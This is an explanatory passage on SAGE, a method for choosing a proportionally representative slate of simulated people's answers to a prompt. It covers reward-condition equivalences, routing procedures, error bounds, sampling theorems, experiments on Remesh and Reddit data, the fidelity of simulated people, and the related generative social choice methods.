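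A higher reward then always means a shorter distance. For example, a reward of at least 0.5 means a distance of at most 1, and vice versa. Reward PJR+ and mPJR+ are therefore the same condition, and the Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule, which grows balls around candidates, selects the same answers as a version that gradually lowers a reward threshold.

The drawback of giving every vector the same length is that a person who hardly cares about a question gets the same range of rewards as someone whose life depends on it. The condition therefore depends on the number of people, but not on how strongly they feel.

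### Three ways to choose the slate

The most thorough procedure, simulate then route, queries all n simulated people, evaluates every answer with their reward functions, and uses the rule to select k answers. This always satisfies reward PJR+, even if rewards don't factorise, but it takes n queries to get k answers.

The second procedure, route then simulate, places each person at their preference vector, runs the rule on those points before any answers are generated, and simulates only the k people selected. If every simulation gives the best possible answer for its person, the answers' embeddings equal the preference vectors, so both procedures run the rule on the same points and select the same people.

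A developer may not know anyone's preference vector, for example because some companies sell access to simulated people without revealing the models behind them. The third procedure, "predict, then route", therefore trains a lightweight model to predict the embedding of each simulated person's answer from the prompt and a summary of that person. The system applies the rule to these predictions and queries only the k people selected.

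The rule has to be fast because it runs for every prompt. Kraiczy and colleagues reduce its running time to the order of mn · log n, with no separate term that grows with k. After sorting the people by distance from each candidate, the program mainly tracks payments. Each person who pays for an answer spends their whole remaining budget, except possibly the last person to pay for it, so there are at most n + k payments. For 1,000 simulated people, this takes on the order of ten million steps.

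### How errors weaken the guarantee

Two kinds of error can make a slate less representative. The fidelity gap is the largest angle between any person's preference vector and the embedding of their simulated answer. The prediction error is the largest angle between the predicted and actual embeddings of any simulated answer.

Suppose a group is large enough to claim ℓ answers and all its members are within an angle θ of some answer left off the slate. The table shows how close ℓ answers on the slate are guaranteed to be to some member. The last column uses θ = 20°, a fidelity gap of 10° and a prediction error of 5°.

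| Procedure | Queries | Guaranteed angle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate, then route, with known rewards | n | θ | 20° |
| Simulate, then route, using only the answers' embeddings | n | θ + 2 × fidelity gap | 40° |
| Route, then simulate | k | θ + fidelity gap + the smaller of θ and the fidelity gap | 40° |
| Predict, then route | k | θ + 2 × fidelity gap + 4 × prediction error | 60° |

In this example, the group could have had an answer worth at least 0.94 to every member, but predict-then-route guarantees only that some member gets an answer worth 0.5. The bound comes from applying the triangle inequality to angles.

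1. Start at a member's predicted position. Going to the member's simulated answer, then to their preference vector, then to the omitted answer, then to that answer's predicted position covers at most the prediction error, the fidelity gap, θ and the prediction error again.
2. The rule satisfies mPJR+ for the predicted positions. So at least ℓ selected people have predicted positions within that total angle of some member's.
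3. Going from that member's preference vector to their predicted position adds the fidelity gap and the prediction error. Going from the selected person's predicted position to their actual answer adds the prediction error once more.

Both errors are maxima, so one badly simulated person out of 1,000 can ruin the guarantee for everybody. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are typically about 90° apart, so a 90° guarantee is almost useless. With θ = 20°, a fidelity gap of 35° is enough to raise the guarantee to 90°, even if the predictions are perfect.

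### How many people need a simulation?

Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample can stand in for a large population. If the population has H people, the sample size is

n = ln(2kH/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up.

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure and ε is the slack in group size. The theorem assumes perfect simulations. With probability at least 1 − δ, a slate that satisfies mPJR+ for the sample also satisfies a weaker version for the population. In the weaker version, a group needs at least a share ℓ/k + ε of the population to claim ℓ answers, and those answers are within 4θ of some member instead of θ.

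The factor of 4 comes from the proof.

1. For each person j and each ℓ, take the share ℓ/k + ε of the population closest to j. There are at most kH such sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample is likely to contain at least ℓ quotas from every one of them.
2. Suppose a large enough group is within θ of j's answer. The set closest to j is then also within θ of it, so the sampled people in this set are within 2θ of one another.
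3. By mPJR+, at least ℓ answers on the slate are within 2θ of some of these sampled people.
4. Going from a group member to j's answer, then to a sampled person, then to an answer on the slate covers at most θ + θ + 2θ.

The 2019 sampling theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't weaken the distance guarantee like this, but its sample size grows faster with k.

Kraiczy and colleagues give an example with 8 billion people, k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03. They report a sample of roughly 9,000, but their formula gives 15,997. It gives 8,999 for ε = 0.04, so they probably misstated either ε or the sample size. The main conclusion, that the required sample grows slowly with the population, still holds because population size appears only inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.03, going from 340 million people, about the population of the United States, to 8 billion adds only about 1,750 simulations.

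The slack matters more for small groups. With ε = 0.03, a group needs 13% of the population to be guaranteed one answer and 23% to be guaranteed two. A group with exactly 10% meets the Hare quota for k = 10 but has no guarantee. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the threshold for one answer only to 11% and requires about 144,000 simulations. Raising k to 15 while keeping ε at 0.03 lowers it to 9.7% and requires only about 16,200 simulations, although each prompt takes five more queries.

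The theorem also covers only one prompt at a time. A developer who reuses a sample for many prompts should expect the guarantee to fail on up to 5% of them. Making it hold for a million prompts at once, with the same 5% chance of any failure, takes about 23,700 simulations, which is still manageable. This assumes that the prompts don't depend on who is in the sample.

Kraiczy and colleagues prove a second bound that doesn't depend on the population size or k but grows with the number of dimensions. It is unlikely to help with text embeddings, because with 500 dimensions and ε = 0.03, its main term is about two million before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

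### The experiments

Kraiczy and colleagues tested "predict, then route" in two domains. The first used a session on Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on each other's. The 310 participants, recruited to match the US population, discussed the 2024 campus protests. The researchers simulated each participant by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, the person's demographic details, written opinions and votes. The session had only four questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 generated 1,000 more on ten related topics for training and testing.

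The second domain was personal advice from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data covered 992 posts and 4,567 users. The simulator was HumanLM, which other researchers had trained on this data to match features of users' real responses, such as emotion and stance. Because the exact test for mPJR+ is slow, Kraiczy and colleagues evaluated on a sample of 300 users.

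In both domains, they used the preference embeddings of Blair and colleagues. They fine-tuned a copy of that embedding model to predict where each simulated answer would lie, with a training objective that also rewarded it for preserving the distances between people. They then compared four ways of choosing k people, for every k from 3 to 10:

- running the rule on everyone's actual simulated answers;
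- running the rule on the predicted embeddings;
- running k-means on the predicted embeddings and taking the person nearest each cluster centre;
- choosing people at random.

Running the rule on the actual answers satisfies mPJR+ on every prompt by construction. Of the three methods that need less computation, the rule on predicted embeddings had the highest satisfaction rate in both domains at every k. All three rates fell as k grew. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest this is because larger slates must also represent smaller groups, and prediction errors affect those groups more. The test is pass or fail, so a slate that misses by a fraction of a degree counts the same as one that ignores 40% of people. Measuring how far each slate falls short would be more informative.

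Kraiczy and colleagues also show the results for six prompts with k = 4:

| Method | Simulations queried | Prompts on which the slate satisfied mPJR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on actual answers | all | 6 of 6 |
| Rule on predicted embeddings | 4 | 5 of 6 |
| k-means on predicted embeddings | 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Random choice | 4 | 3 of 6 |

These six are not a random selection, since the researchers favoured prompts whose answers are easy to plot in two dimensions.

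The comparison supports the rule over k-means for this purpose. However, prediction may be harder in a real product than in the Remesh test, where the predictor received a summary of each simulated person's answers to training questions on the same ten topics as the test questions. The predictor might do considerably worse on an unrelated subject.

One of the six prompts asked whether pension fund managers should be legally allowed to consider ethical or political factors, even if this slightly reduces returns. About 80% of the simulated participants were in favour. The rule chose four answers in favour and none against, which satisfies mPJR+ because the opponents made up less than a quarter of the group. k-means chose three in favour and one against, which violates mPJR+ because the dense cluster of people in favour had too few answers close to it.

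The k-means slate seems more useful to someone who wants to know what people think, and its three-to-one split is closer to the real split than four to nothing. But mPJR+ doesn't require the one-sided slate. The first three answers use three quotas of budget and leave exactly one unspent. If the fourth place goes to the answer of anyone who still has some budget, the slate satisfies mPJR+, because any group with enough unspent budget to object must include that person. The opponents probably had most of their budget left, so a developer could fill the last place with one of their answers and still satisfy mPJR+.

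### How faithful are simulated people?

Kraiczy and colleagues had no access to people's real rewards, so they treated the simulated answers as everyone's true preferences, which assumes the fidelity gap is zero. Their experiments therefore measure how well a slate represents the simulated answers, and a slate could pass every test while misrepresenting the real participants.

The Reddit results give a reason to worry about this. When the human blamed the poster and both the human and HumanLM gave clear verdicts, HumanLM cleared the poster 87% of the time. Suppose that 20% of people would blame the poster, and that the simulator makes this error at the same rate and no errors in the other direction. Only 2.6% of the simulated people would then blame the poster. With k = 10, a quota is 10% of the population, so the real group makes up two quotas, but its simulated version is far below one.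 About 77% of real people would have to blame the poster for the simulated group to reach 10%.

The Remesh answers are also probably more alike than real participants' answers would have been. In the pension example, all four answers chosen by the rule begin with the same 18 words and add the condition that the fund must stay financially sound. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) treats diversity, meaning how well a simulation matches the variation among humans, as a central requirement.

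For choosing a slate, diversity may matter more than simulating each individual accurately. If the simulator swaps Ana's and Ben's opinions, the fidelity gap could be large, but the set of opinions is unchanged. A slate that satisfies mPJR+ for the simulated people therefore also satisfies it for the real ones, and the only harm is wrong information about who holds which view. It is much worse if the simulator replaces a minority's opinions with the majority's, because the rule then can't give that minority its share.

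Broader evidence on simulations is mixed. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work in which AI-generated personas reproduced most of the main findings of media-effects experiments. It also cites a study in which language models could predict the outcomes of economic field experiments but did worse on sensitive subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms. A simulation can reproduce an experiment's main finding without getting the spread of opinions right, so the successes are only weak evidence that simulations are good enough for SAGE. The poor results on sensitive subjects are more worrying, because SAGE is meant for contentious questions of that kind. Predictions for individuals seem even weaker, judging by Kirk and colleagues' poor results for simulated users.

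More information about each person may help. The newsletter Turing Post describes a study that built simulated individuals from two-hour interviews, survey answers or both. The researchers tested them on further survey questions, personality measures, economic games and social-science experiments, and compared them with a demographics-only baseline. The Remesh simulations used much less information than a two-hour interview provides, but more than demographics alone.

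A simulation that matches past answers may still fail on new questions. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that it is hard to tell why a simulated person reached a judgement, or how a new scenario changed it. This matters for SAGE because almost every prompt is a new scenario. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, call for guardrails and for reports on how developers build and deploy such simulations. Kraiczy and colleagues warn against deploying their router without accurate simulations, confidence estimates and a suitable user interface.

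The Remesh data would allow a more direct test. For each of the four original questions, a researcher could hide the participants' real answers, simulate them from the rest of the data, choose a slate, and check whether it satisfies mPJR+ for the real answers. Four questions are too few to establish much, but a large drop in the satisfaction rate would show that simulation fidelity is the main limitation. A sample of 310 is also small for claims about the whole country. With k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula for uniform sampling gives a slack of about 20 percentage points, so even with perfect simulations a group would need about 30% of the US population to be sure of one answer on the slate.

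### Writing new statements instead

A system can also write statements that represent groups instead of choosing from individuals' answers. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. In a pilot with hundreds of participants, the method produced five statements to represent the US population's views on chatbot personalisation.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. The number of supporters a statement needs is proportional to its length, so with 1,000 people and a limit of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 200 supporters.

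1. Start with the highest level of approval. Ask a language model to write the statement, up to a given length, that the most remaining people would approve at that level.
2. Ask a language model to predict which people actually approve of it at that level.
3. If there are enough supporters to pay for the statement, add it to the slate and remove that many of them, starting with those who like it most.
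4. If not, try other lengths, then lower levels of approval.

A group can therefore get a statement that all its members like even if none of them wrote it. In SAGE, by contrast, the best available answer is always one that some simulated person gives. The advantage depends on the language model finding a good statement. Boehmer and colleagues prove that their fairness guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes larger errors, such as misjudging people's approval or missing the most popular statement. The method can be used without knowing how large these errors are.

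Their guarantee assigns each person to one statement, with the number of people assigned to a statement proportional to its length. A group has an objection if it has enough members for the length of a statement that they would all approve at some level, but each of them is assigned to a statement they approve less than that. Like fully justified representation, the guarantee relies on a common scale, so "strongly approve" has to mean the same thing for different people.

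The assignment prevents small groups from getting too much space. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one equally long statement for each side would mislead readers about how common each view is. Boehmer and colleagues' condition requires the majority's statements to take up 90% of the length limit.

Counting words instead of answers also softens the threshold that left the pension opponents without a claim. With k = 4, a group with 20% of the people is too small to claim an answer, but with a limit of 100 words it can claim a statement of up to 20 words. A statement that short is often enough to let readers know that a minority view exists.

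Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the statements and predict approval. On four data sets drawn from drug reviews and a public deliberation about city improvements, the method beat four baselines on user satisfaction and proportionality. But as in SAGE, the guarantee depends on how well a language model predicts what people think.

Kraiczy and colleagues point out that writing statements this way takes many calls to a language model, which is too slow while a user waits for an answer. The generated statements can be shown to readers as they are, but SAGE still has to merge its k answers into one response. Kraiczy and colleagues leave the merging to future work, so there is no guarantee yet that the final response will include a fairly chosen minority answer. For contentious questions that many users ask, a developer could avoid both the delay and the merging by generating a slate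 in advance.
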